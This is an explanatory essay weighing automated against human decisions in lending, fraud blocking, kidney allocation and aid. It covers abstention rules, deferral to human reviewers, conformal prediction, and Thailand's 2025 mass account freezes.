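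The automated loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. Both figures are relative, so if 5% of the human underwriters' loans defaulted, about 4.7% of the automated loans would. That difference is modest, though a lender with hundreds of thousands of loans would notice it.

People and the automated system performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans. The system did better on riskier and more complex ones, where human performance fell and the system's stayed fairly stable. This contradicts the common assumption that software can handle routine cases but people are needed for difficult ones.

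Some of the machine's advantage may have little to do with prediction. The advantage was larger at thresholds where Jansen and colleagues saw a high potential for agency conflict, meaning that the person deciding may gain from a loan that is bad for the lender. In *Rise of the Machines*, slides discussing the study, Indarte (2021) asks how much of the advantage comes from better incentives and how much from better use of information. If the cause is incentives, a lender could get some of the benefit by changing how it pays and supervises its staff.

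Profit is also an imperfect measure of whether the model or people make fewer mistakes. The automated loans had fewer defaults, but they also had higher interest rates, which a borrower has no reason to see as a sign of accuracy. A lender's profit also leaves out the harm to applicants it wrongly refuses.

Some borrowers gain from better prediction. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring, and estimated that it raised profits by roughly $1,000 a loan. About half of the increase came from screening out high-risk borrowers, and the rest from offering more generous loans to low-risk ones.

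### Is there a right to a human decision?

Even if a model errs less, people might have a right to a human decision from the state. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right:

- a human decision might be more accurate across the population
- people have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons
- a machine might fail to consider the individual or to reason properly
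- automated decisions might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that none of the arguments he considers justifies a general right to a human decision. On accuracy, he argues that machines can predict with fewer errors than people and still have room to improve, so such a right could block progress. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay on his argument, sums up his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans."

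The complaint that models are opaque doesn't persuade Huq either, because nobody can look inside a judge's mind. Courts have developed elaborate rules for testing what people say about their own reasons, and experts have methods for examining models. Huq also points out that people choose a system's design and training data, so no decision is purely a machine's. He suggests that people want a human to intervene after the machine has processed their case.

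Two of his examples show that people can be harmed both when a good model is dropped and when a model's mistake goes unchecked. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. The human method that replaced it found far fewer. In Arkansas, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

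Huq responds to cases like Taylor's by proposing a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision," which people could enforce in court and which would also protect due process, privacy and equality. He limits his argument to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and with plenty of past data, which includes bail and welfare but excludes many trials. He would not use a machine where no measurable outcome captures what matters, or where the decision requires a moral judgement.

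Some scholars of American administrative law reach a similar conclusion by comparing a model to a measuring instrument. An agency that fines a food company for storing food at too high a temperature must show that its thermometer is accurate but doesn't have to explain the physics. By the same reasoning, an agency could justify a model by showing that it performs at least as well as the current process. Others propose a duty to automate where machines clearly outperform people, and a right to demand automation in those cases.

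The comparison with a thermometer fails when conditions change. Anyone can check a thermometer against another at any time, but a lender may need a year of repayments to find out that its model has drifted. Huq's right has the same problem, because applicants would need it most just after a shock, when nobody can yet show whether the model is well calibrated.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) dispute the argument that humans are so flawed that machines must be better. They say that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle, and that relying on what can be counted changes the decision itself. This is a strong objection to automating decisions about mercy or blame. It is weaker for small loans, where the lender mainly wants to know whether the applicant will repay and a number can represent that well.

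### The pandemic as a test

The comparisons in New York bail decisions and car lending don't show how models perform against people when conditions change suddenly. The bail data end in 2013, and Rambachan and Ludwig warn that New York substantially changed the conditions for setting bail in 2019. The car-loan experiment took place in stable economic conditions, according to *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025), an unpublished study of American car loans at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

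Khoei compared lenders that relied almost entirely on automated underwriting, such as Ford Credit and Capital One, with lenders that also used human underwriters, such as Toyota and Ally. The data covered new-car loans made from 2018 to 2022. After the pandemic began, default rates at the automated lenders rose relative to those at the mixed lenders.

| Time since the loan began | Average default rate in the sample | Extra rise at fully automated lenders |
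|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 24 months | 2.9% | 1.9 percentage points |
| 36 months | 4.7% | 2.6 percentage points |

These increases are large compared with the averages, and they were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car. Fully automated lenders also raised their interest rates by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, which Khoei interprets as an attempt to cover the extra risk.

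A second analysis looked within two lenders, Nissan and Volkswagen, at borrowers just above and just below credit scores where automation became more common. Automated and human-approved loans defaulted at similar rates before the pandemic, but afterwards the automated loans' default rate within 36 months was higher by an estimated 14.3 percentage points. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, since only 2.7% of all the loans in the sample defaulted within that time. Crossing the cut-off raised the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points, so the method multiplies a small difference in defaults, and any error in it, more than tenfold.

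In comparing the lenders, Khoei adjusted for borrowers' incomes and credit scores, but the two groups of lenders differed in other ways, and the pandemic may have affected their customers differently. This is one study of one shock, but it is much more relevant to fast-changing conditions than a larger study of a quiet period.

Khoei attributes this to human underwriters reacting to current conditions. Government support and payment holidays had temporarily inflated credit scores, while whole industries were about to lay people off. The loans people approved became smaller and shorter relative to the automated ones. The data don't include the underwriters' reasoning, so Khoei's explanation is an inference from the loan terms. Over a longer follow-up, the gap between the two methods narrowed, probably because lenders retrained their models on new data.

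If the 6.8% advantage from the experiment applied to the average 36-month default rate in Khoei's sample, automation would prevent about 0.32 defaults per 100 loans in normal times. In pandemic conditions, its performance relative to people would worsen by 2.6 defaults per 100 loans. Automation would therefore lead to more defaults overall if more than about 12% of loans were made in such conditions (0.32 ÷ 2.6). This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different lenders and borrowers, and it ignores savings on staff. But it shows that a fairly rare shock can cancel a small advantage in normal years.

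None of this proves that a person has to decide every case. A manager could have set the automated system to make smaller, shorter loans without reading any applications. If that had worked as well, the pandemic would be an argument for human control over the rules. Mixed lenders also found it hard to add underwriters when they needed them. Their automated share fell by only 2.6 percentage points, because existing underwriters were busy and training new ones took time.

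### Models that read the news

The newest argument for automation is that a general-purpose language model would go out of date more slowly than a scoring model with a fixed set of inputs, because it could use much of the same information as Khoei's underwriters without waiting for new repayment data. For example, it could read about a factory closure on the morning it was announced and take account of it at once, which the scoring model could not do.

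This claim conflates forecasting public events with predicting what a particular person will do. *ForecastBench* (2024), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, tests the first by asking about events that haven't happened yet, so that a model can't have seen the answers in training. In its first results, expert human forecasters beat the best language model, but models have improved much since then and that ranking may no longer hold. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, which studied an earlier kind of forecasting model, cautions that algorithms don't necessarily beat people in deeply uncertain settings.

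Even a model that predicted unemployment better than any economist might not be able to predict which borrowers will lose their jobs. Journalists and analysts write a lot about the economy but almost nothing about whether a particular customer will miss a payment in a given month.

André Cruz, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner came closer to testing the second ability in *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* (2024). They gave language models descriptions of people based on American census records and asked questions such as whether the person earned more than $50,000. The answers were informative but poorly calibrated, and models tuned to follow instructions tended to be overconfident. A lender couldn't safely compare such answers with a break-even threshold, although newer models may be better calibrated. The questions were also about existing facts, which may be easier to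 infer than a future default or offence.

A convincing test would give a language model, a conventional scorecard and human underwriters the same loan applications before and after an economic shock, record all their predictions at the time, and wait to see which loans were repaid. It would also check whether the language model gave the same answer to the same application twice. If it didn't, the lender would lose the consistency that helped justify replacing people.

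### From a better average to every case

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applications, and its model would make 80 mistakes while its loan officers would make 100. In 950 ordinary cases, the model makes 50 mistakes and the officers make 90. The other 50 applicants have something unusual in their files, such as an error in a credit report, and the model makes 30 mistakes on these while the officers make 10. If the lender has to choose one decision-maker for everybody, it should choose the model. But if it can recognise the 50 unusual files in advance, it can cut its mistakes to 60 by sending them to the officers. The model's better average is therefore a reason to replace the officers only if the lender has no workable way to divide the cases.

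*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for people whom a generally good rule serves badly: how individualized the rule is, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. On this view, a bank might reasonably block a small card payment on fairly weak evidence, but a court would need far more certainty about a particular defendant before detaining him, even if the court's model had the better overall record.

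Knowing which cases to give to people is hard. In the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, human underwriters did worst on risky and complex applications, the ones a car lender would naturally give them. Khoei found that after the pandemic began, the fully automated lenders fell furthest behind on risky borrowers. The lender would have needed to give similar applicants to the model in one year and to its underwriters in the next, and to recognise the change before borrowers defaulted.

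## The case for automating only the clear cases

A lender that wants to send its unusual files to people needs a way to pick them out. One proposal is to have the model decide the cases where its prediction is clear and abstain on the rest, passing them to a person who decides before anything takes effect. A bank's software might then have the final say on most payments, and its analysts on the others.

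Most cases are easy, so automating them would let a small staff spend its time on the few that aren't. But this only works if the model's uncertainty is a good predictor of its mistakes, and that may stop being true when conditions change.

### Allow, block or review

The idea of automating only the clear cases goes back to work on machines that recognise characters. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to misreading a character, declining to read it and reading it correctly. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for declining and how the error rate falls as the machine declines more often. Applied to decisions, Chow's rule is to act, not act, or pass the case on, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

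Take the invented payment firm, which loses £380 on a missed fraud and £20 on a wrongful block. Suppose it can also have an analyst review a payment for £5, and that the analyst is always right. For a payment with probability p of being fraudulent, allowing it costs p × £380 on average, blocking it costs (1 − p) × £20, and reviewing it costs £5. So

- allowing is cheaper than reviewing when 380p < 5, or p < 1.3%
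- blocking is cheaper than reviewing when 20(1 − p) < 5, or p > 75%.

The firm should allow payments with a probability of fraud below 1.3%, block those above 75% and send everything in between to an analyst. The review range extends much closer to 0% than to 100% because a missed fraud costs much more than a wrongful block. For example, an analyst reviews a payment with a 2% probability of fraud as well as one with a 70% probability.

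Review is most valuable at the old break-even point of 5%, where allowing and blocking each cost £19 on average and a review saves £14. At 74%, blocking costs £5.20, so a review saves only 20p.

The rule needs accurate probabilities mainly near its two thresholds. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which both kinds of error cost the same and a review costs a fifth as much. The machine should then act alone above 80% or below 20%, so it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. For the payment firm's model, the thresholds are 1.3% and 75%. Being accurate there is still hard, because it takes a lot of data to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

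### When reviewers err or queues fill

If a review costs £c, the firm should allow payments below c/380 and block those above 1 − c/20. As c rises, the two thresholds converge, meeting at 5% when a review costs £19. Above that price, no payment is worth reviewing, and the firm needs only one threshold.

| Review | Allow below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| £5, always right | 1.3% | 75% |
| £12, always right | 3.2% | 40% |
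| £19, always right | 5% | 5% |
| £5, wrong on 10% of frauds and 10% of honest payments | 2.0% | 23% |

The value of review depends heavily on the analyst's accuracy, which is not always high in practice. The analyst in the last row releases one fraud in ten. At a 50% fraud probability, asking her therefore costs £25 on average, while blocking the payment costs £10. A modest error rate removes most of the case for reviewing suspicious payments, although it hardly affects the lower threshold.

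When the queue is full, the cost of a review should include the value of the other review the analysts could have done instead. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule that allows for this, because the cost of passing a case on can differ between cases. If the effective price of a review rises from £5 to £12, the band shrinks to between 3.2% and 40%, and the firm keeps the reviews that save the most. Working through the queue from the highest score down would be a mistake, because the analysts would start with payments where a review saves the firm only pennies.

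Another approach is to cap the workload. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes Pietraszek's method, which minimises cost while keeping the share of cases passed on below a fixed limit. A cap makes staffing predictable, but it works badly in a crisis. If 2% of the firm's million daily payments fall in the band and each review takes six minutes, the reviews take 2,000 hours a day, or 250 people on eight-hour shifts. If a new kind of fraud then doubles the number of uncertain payments, a capped system will decide the extra 20,000 itself, when its predictions are least trustworthy. Hiring more people takes time, as car lenders found in the pandemic.

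### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule passes a case to a person when the model is unsure, but the person may be even less likely to be right. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a loan and the loan officer has a 60% chance, deferring to the officer makes a correct decision less likely. If the figures are 90% and 99%, it may be worth deferring even though the model is fairly confident.

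Learning to defer involves training a model to predict when a person would do better. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) write in *When Should Humans Step In?* that these methods typically train a component called a rejector to choose between the model and the person, or train the system to improve their joint performance.

Training a rejector requires records of how people performed on similar cases, and a lender's records lack outcomes for the applicants its officers refused. The records also go out of date as people's relative strengths change. A rejector trained on the car-loan experiment would probably not have sent risky borrowers to human underwriters, who might have handled them better once the pandemic began.

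Tan and colleagues propose splitting each case between a language model and people, rather than splitting the caseload. The model assesses every aspect of a case, and people assess only a few, preferably those that matter to the outcome and on which the model's answers don't predict what a person would say. If the model is always too generous by the same amount, a person adds little, even when that amount is large, because a simple correction fixes it.

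The researchers tested this by predicting the average reviewer scores of 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They based the predictions on ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and the evidence for its claims. The predictions were about as good when humans assessed three aspects and a language model assessed all ten as when humans assessed all ten. With GPT-5-mini, the average error was 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, against 0.481 with human assessments of all ten.

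Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the "human" assessments from old reviews, so no reviewer took part in the experiment. The same reviews also supplied the scores to be predicted, which makes the results look better than they would in practice. When they predicted the scores of other reviewers instead, the three aspects still gave most of the benefit. The method also worked when they fitted it to the 2019 papers and tested it on the 2021 papers, though this is only one test of change over time.

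The choice of aspects also showed little sign of needing to vary from case to case. When it could choose three, the best-performing rule picked evidence, originality and significance for every paper. It never picked ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that institutions decide in advance to leave such rare but important matters to people. A benefits agency could do the same for signs of domestic violence, which might appear in very few files but change the right decision.

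### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Unlike Chow's rule, conformal prediction offers a guarantee about how often the system will be wrong. For each new payment, it first assumes the payment is honest and measures how strange it would look among past payments with known outcomes, then assumes it is fraudulent and does the same. It keeps an answer if more than a chosen share of the examples, say 5%, look at least as strange. The resulting set may contain one answer, both or neither.

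Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, turn this into a rule for abstaining. The system acts when the set contains exactly one answer and otherwise passes the case on. The two reasons for passing it on match a distinction in a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. A set with both answers leads to an ambiguity rejection, because the case would look normal with either answer. An empty set leads to a novelty rejection, because the case looks unlike anything in the records.

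With the cut-off at 5%, the set will contain the true answer 95% of the time, however good or bad the underlying model is. A poor model just produces more sets that contain both answers. But this guarantee covers all the sets, and a set with both answers can't be wrong. The errors therefore fall on the other cases. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the error rate among the cases the system decides is

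(target error rate − share of empty sets) / share of sets with one answer.

If the target error rate is 5%, no prediction sets are empty and 40% contain one answer, the system will be wrong in 12.5% of the cases it decides. A manager who read the 5% as a limit on the share of automatic decisions that are wrong would be badly misled. In one test, the method couldn't decide more than about 40% of cases at any setting.

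When the event to be predicted is rare, such as one fraud in a thousand payments, a system could meet the 5% target by answering "honest" every time. A version called Mondrian conformal prediction avoids this by giving separate guarantees for frauds and honest payments.

All these guarantees assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption because June's payments differ from March's. The formula above can estimate the error rate from the sets alone, which helps a firm with slow feedback because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But because the formula doesn't use outcomes, it can keep producing a reassuring figure after the guarantee has failed.

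Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the assumption. Their method re-estimates a single setting as outcomes arrive, so that later sets include more possible answers when earlier sets have missed the true answer too often. They prove that it reaches the desired error rate over long periods however the data change, and they tested it on two real datasets.

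A long-run average can hide a short period of frequent errors. An error rate of 4% on 90 days and 14% on the other ten averages 5%, but that average doesn't help someone wrongly refused during those ten days. The method also needs outcome data, so it works best where the correct answer to every case is known quickly. Many lenders and courts learn outcomes late or only for some cases.

### A test on kidneys

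*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tests another form of abstention in the allocation of kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Nearly 30% of recovered kidneys went unused in 2023. Hospitals receive offers in the order of a priority list, and a kidney can deteriorate while the offers continue. Staff can offer a hard-to-place kidney out of order to save time, but this skips patients higher on the list.

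Two models each estimate the chance that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Pollack and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to needlessly taking a kidney out of order. The normal order is therefore the better choice if the chance of early acceptance is at least two-thirds. A model gives an answer only if its whole 99% confidence interval for that chance lies on one side of two-thirds. The system passes the kidney on if neither model gives an answer or if their answers conflict.

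On 21,574 kidneys that the researchers had held back for testing, the system decided 93.5% and deferred the other 6.5%.

| Result from the two models | Share of kidneys | Share predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both sure, same action | 79.4% | 85% |
| Only one sure | 14.2% | 58% |
| Neither sure, or opposite actions | 6.5% | 70%, by a third model |

The middle row is surprising because the system decided these cases itself, yet it was wrong about 42% of them, more often than the third model was on the cases it deferred. This can happen because a probability can be estimated precisely even when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose 55% of kidneys of a certain type find an early taker. With enough data, the interval around 55% becomes narrow, and since it lies below two-thirds, the system takes all of those kidneys out of order. This is the best policy given the stated costs, but it is the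 wrong choice for 55 kidneys in every hundred. The system defers when it has too little evidence about a type of kidney, not when the outcome is close to a coin toss. If a doctor could learn something useful by looking at those close cases, Chow's rule might send many more of them to her.

The study used a third model in place of the human reviewer, so it doesn't show what a doctor would do. The benefits are also projections. The system flagged 70.1% of the better-quality kidneys that had gone unused. Applying its overall rate of 43.9% to the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023 gives about 3,700 that staff could have tried to place faster, but nobody knows how many would have reached a patient.

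The study is a weak test of changing conditions. Its data came from 2016 to 2019 and 2023 to 2025, leaving out the years that Covid-19 disrupted, and the researchers divided donors between training and testing at random rather than by date, so the models were trained and tested on the same years. Some of the models' rules apply only to kidneys recovered before 2020, or only to later ones, which suggests that acceptance patterns changed between the two periods.

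### Confident and wrong

The most serious weakness of this approach is that a model can be confident and wrong after drift, so it fails to abstain. Suppose thieves find a way to make their payments look like ordinary grocery shopping, and the model gives these payments a 0.5% fraud probability when the true figure is 10%. Allowing each one now costs the firm £38 on average, so a £5 review would be worth it. But 0.5% is below the 1.3% threshold, so no analyst sees the payments.

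*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. This can help if the estimation errors are stable. If they change every month, the firm needs recent outcomes to keep updating the thresholds.

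A check for novelty may flag a payment from a country the firm has never dealt with, but it can't detect a change when the cases look familiar and only their relationship to the outcome is different. Early in the pandemic, inflated credit scores made many applicants look safer than before, so a model that referred uncertain cases to a person would probably have referred fewer of them.

A model can also make confident mistakes because it was trained to predict the wrong thing. The kidney models learned what hospitals had accepted in the past, and medical opinion can change. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the 113 rules behind the system's decisions with published research. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Hospitals had tended to turn down these donors'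 kidneys, although recent studies suggest that many work well. The audit was exploratory, and doctors still need to check it. But a few specialists could review all 113 rules, and doing so could reveal mistakes that the models make with complete confidence.

A simpler safeguard, recommended by Tan and colleagues, is to have people fully review a random fraction of the clear cases too. Reviewing 1,000 allowed payments a day would cost the payment firm £5,000 a day. Suppose the grocery scheme added 5,000 missed frauds a day, at a cost of £1.9 million. The sample would contain about five of them on the first day, compared with about one missed fraud every ten days before the scheme began. This assumes that an analyst can recognise the new fraud, which may be optimistic if the thieves imitate shoppers well.

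### Letting the machine grant but not refuse

Another way to limit the damage is to give the system one-sided authority. It may grant a loan, a benefit or release from jail on its own, but only a person may refuse, however confident the prediction. This rule keeps the lower threshold and removes the upper one, so every case that isn't clearly safe goes to a person.

Letting a machine approve but not refuse suits decisions where a wrongful refusal does much more harm than a wrongful approval. An agency can try to recover a benefit it paid by mistake, but it can't undo a month in which a family went without food. This arrangement also makes the machine easier to check. The lender eventually finds out whether borrowers repaid the loans the machine approved, and the missing outcomes are mostly those of applicants whom people refused. If conditions change, the machine's new mistakes will be bad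 loans or missed frauds, which the institution has every reason to notice.

In Fulton County, a rule that automatically released low-scoring defendants might have freed many of the people who spent their whole pretrial period in jail. It would also have released any low-scoring defendants judges had detained for a good reason that the score left out.

One-sided authority can be expensive for payments. At a 90% fraud probability, blocking costs £2 on average and review by an infallible analyst costs £5, so requiring a review adds only £3. If the analyst is wrong 10% of the time, the average cost of review rises to £39.40 because she releases some fraudulent payments. A bank would need a strong reason to accept that, such as evidence that a wrongful block does its customers far more harm than the £20 assumed in the example.

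The system must also be able to withhold approval. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini directly whether to accept each conference paper, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 that the conference had rejected. If such a system could approve papers on its own, almost every paper would be accepted. GPT-5-mini is a cheap model, and a stronger one might be more selective.

When there isn't enough for everyone, granting something to one person means refusing it to another. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a system for humanitarian aid that may queue households for human review but may not reject anyone. Its planner picks households and aid packages within a budget. Its model of people's moral judgements was trained on 104 million simulated responses, with no judgements from real people. Nowak says that recovering preferences planted in a simulation is no evidence of what people value.

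Nowak also ran the planner on real household surveys from Somalia, Bangladesh, Libya and Colombia, with a budget equal to a quarter of the households' shortfall over three months. The planner left out between 23% and 78% of the households in the most food-insecure categories. Some omissions were unavoidable on that budget, so it is more useful to compare the planner with a simple rule that gives cash first to the households with the worst diets. In the Somali survey, the planner left out 23% of the most food-insecure households and the rule left out 43%. In Bangladesh the planner did much worse than the rule, at 64% against 38%, and in Colombia the two were about equal, at 78% and 76%. The Libyan survey had only ten households in these categories, too few for a meaningful comparison.

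The planner leaves out needy households because it selects for the largest predicted improvement per dollar, which is not always in the poorest home. It tends to favour smaller households because helping eight people costs more than helping two but counts the same. If officials review only the queue and the budget runs out, the planner has in effect refused everyone else, even though no household outside the queue receives a formal rejection. To make those refusals themselves, officials would have to examine the households outside the queue before spending the money.

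## The case for blocking at once and reviewing afterwards

Some people argue that for urgent decisions, such as whether to stop a suspicious bank transfer, the system should block first and a person should review the case afterwards. If the bank takes a day to examine the transfer, the money will often be gone, whereas officials can take a day to examine households before spending an aid budget because the money will still be there.

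The argument depends on two claims: that waiting allows a loss nobody can reverse, and that the bank can reverse a wrongful block. The first is largely true of payments, but whether a block can be reversed depends on what the bank blocks and for how long.

### Seconds to decide

Card payments are approved or declined too quickly for an analyst to take part in the decision. The shop's bank sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and the issuer approves or declines it "within seconds," according to MEA Finance's *Visa modernizes payment processing for acquirers*. If the issuer's system is down, Visa's network answers in its place, using limits that the issuer set in advance. This takes milliseconds, according to the Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*.

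European banks generally used to bundle transfers and send them at set times of day, which left more time to check them. An instant transfer in euros now has to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, and the payer's bank must restore the payer's account if it gets no confirmation, according to Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024). European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* reports that the rule has applied to eurozone banks since October 2025.

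The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2024/886 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) describes how a short time limit can lead banks to reject transfers they would otherwise check. Banks were screening the payer and recipient of each transfer against lists of people under EU sanctions. Staff who checked flagged transfers found that the large majority involved nobody on the lists. They had no time to check instant transfers, so banks rejected the flagged ones.

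The European Union responded by requiring banks to screen their own customers against these lists at least once a day, instead of screening each instant transfer. This works for sanctions because a bank can check a name before any payment begins. It helps less with fraud, where the payment itself is often what looks suspicious.

Waiting for the victim to complain is usually too slow. In 2025 the governor of the Bank of Thailand said that victims took more than 18 hours on average to realise they had been scammed, but the money was gone in three minutes. East & Partners' *Thai Central Bank Fights Back Against Digital Scams* (2025) reports his speech and adds that PromptPay, the national payment system, handles more than 76 million transactions a day. If banks flagged one in a thousand of those and each review took six minutes, they would need 950 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Even then,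 most reviews would finish too late if the bank let the payment through in the meantime.

### What fraud costs

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, attributes €2.5 billion of the 2024 total to bank transfers and €1.3 billion to cards. Consumers bore 85% of the losses on transfers, according to European Business Magazine.

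Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the United Kingdom in 2025, according to figures from the trade body UK Finance reported in LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025*. They stole another £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, up 8% on a year earlier, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*. Losses from scams in which the victim made the payment rose by 22% to £316 million, of which victims got back 65%, while losses from payments made by the thief fell by 2%. Scams in which the victim pays are harder to stop because the real customer is using her own phone, and she may insist that the bank let the payment through.

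These losses are a good reason to let a system act before a person can, though they don't show how many legitimate payments banks also stop. UK Finance says banks prevented £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, but that total includes only successful blocks.

One likely reason the other blocks matter is that fraud is rare. In the European figures, it was about 0.002% of the value of all transactions, or €20 in every €1 million. Suppose a system stops 90% of fraudulent payments by value and wrongly stops only 0.1% of legitimate ones. For each €1 million, it will stop €18 of fraud and about €1,000 of legitimate payments. The fraud rate on everyday card payments is probably higher, because the total includes very large business transfers. But even at ten times the rate, most of the money the system stopped would be from legitimate payments.

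### An hour's hold and a week's freeze

The need to act quickly justifies a block before a person has looked at the case, but not keeping it in place for a week. Once the money is safe, someone has time to check, and the longer that takes, the more the block harms an honest customer.

The invented payment firm from earlier saves £380 when it stops a fraud. It could respond to a suspicious payment in several ways, each with its own break-even probability. The costs to the honest customer are also made up.

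| Action | Cost if the customer is honest | Break-even probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment for an hour | £2 | 0.5% |
| Refuse the payment | £20 | 5% |
| Freeze an account holding a month's wages for a week | £600 | 61% |

A 3% chance of fraud is enough to justify the hold, but far too low to justify the freeze. This comparison slightly understates the value of the freeze, which may prevent several frauds. If the freeze saved £3,000, its break-even probability would fall to 17%, still more than thirty times the figure for the hold. The hold's break-even probability would double to about 1% if an hour's checking uncovered only half of the frauds.

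Reversibility therefore matters more than speed. Holding a payment for an hour usually does no harm. Unfreezing an account after a week restores the balance, but the customer may already have missed the rent or borrowed money for food. The length of the block is only a rough guide to the harm, since an hour's delay to a deposit on a flat could lose someone the flat. Still, it makes sense to let a system impose a short hold on weak evidence, and to require a person's decision before the hold becomes a freeze.

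### Thailand's frozen traders

A block can last much longer than the emergency, as happened in Thailand in September 2025. Authorities there were trying to recover stolen money from mule accounts, which criminals use to pass money on, sometimes without the owner's knowledge. They traced the money from one account to the next and froze every account it had passed through, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025). Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, said victims took about 20 hours to report a scam, by which time the criminals had spread the money around, so "we have to cast a wide net."

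The criminals had also changed their methods. They used to send money through a chain of mule accounts and convert it into cryptocurrency. A police commander said in The Nation's *Cyber police to revise account freezing criteria following social outcry* that they had begun using mule accounts to buy goods for resale, first from large retailers and then from small vendors, so a fruit seller could now receive stolen money through an ordinary sale.

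The authorities were following a money trail, not a trained model's prediction, so this is evidence about blocking first rather than about the accuracy of such models. But the rule failed much as a model does under drift, because receiving money from a mule account had become a less reliable sign that the recipient was also a mule.

Banks suspended about 10,000 accounts in the week of 7–11 September, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Tomas's *Thailand Banks Scramble to Unlock 3 Million Online Sellers' Accounts* (2025) put the number of frozen accounts at more than three million, which would take almost six years at 10,000 a week. The central bank's governor said later that week that it had dealt with over 2.8 million mule accounts, but did not say over what period, so the three million may be a running total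 mistaken for a sudden freeze.

Even the smaller number of freezes did a lot of damage. Wipharat Khun-at, who runs a durian shop in Khon Kaen, had 160,000 baht (about $5,000) frozen that was still locked seven days later, according to the Thai Examiner. Another vendor, who took 70–80% of daily sales by bank transfer, told The Phuket News that a freeze would make it impossible to buy stock. Food sellers put up signs refusing transfers, and people queued at cash machines. The central bank later confirmed that fear of the freezes had caused unusual withdrawals, which ended by October, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). Many people who changed how they paid had probably never had an account frozen, so a count of wrongful blocks would leave out this disruption.

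Officials objected to the word "freeze." In The Nation's *DES explains money trail suspension, not account seizure* (2025), the head civil servant at the digital ministry said that banks suspended only the money that came from suspected accounts, and customers could still use the rest. This is much better than locking the whole account, but it does little to help a trader who needs the suspended money to buy tomorrow's stock.

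### How many of the freezes were wrong?

Officials reviewed just over 100 cases on 14 September and released 11. According to The Nation, most of the others had a direct link to the fraudulent money trail, which would mean that about one complaint in ten was justified. Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* instead quotes Daranee as saying that only 11 accounts were unfrozen immediately "due to verification limitations," in which case the number of justified complaints was not yet known.

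A review will mostly confirm the original block if the reviewer applies the same test. The accounts were suspended because they were linked to stolen money, and a fruit seller whom a criminal paid with that money has such a link.

More than 1,300 people asked the government's centre to release their money, but only 300 supplied the information it needed, and it released the money in about 10% of those cases. The other thousand or so requests are not evidence of guilt. We also can't apply the 10% to all suspended accounts. It could overstate the share suspended by mistake if guilty account holders are less likely to complain, or understate it if innocent ones don't know how to complain.

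The usual argument that blocking can't wait for a review was also fairly weak here. By the time a victim reported a scam, the money had been moving for most of a day. Some of it could still have disappeared while somebody checked the next account, but 10,000 accounts a week is a manageable number to review. At 15 minutes each, about 63 people working 40-hour weeks could have checked them all for evidence such as a long record of ordinary sales.

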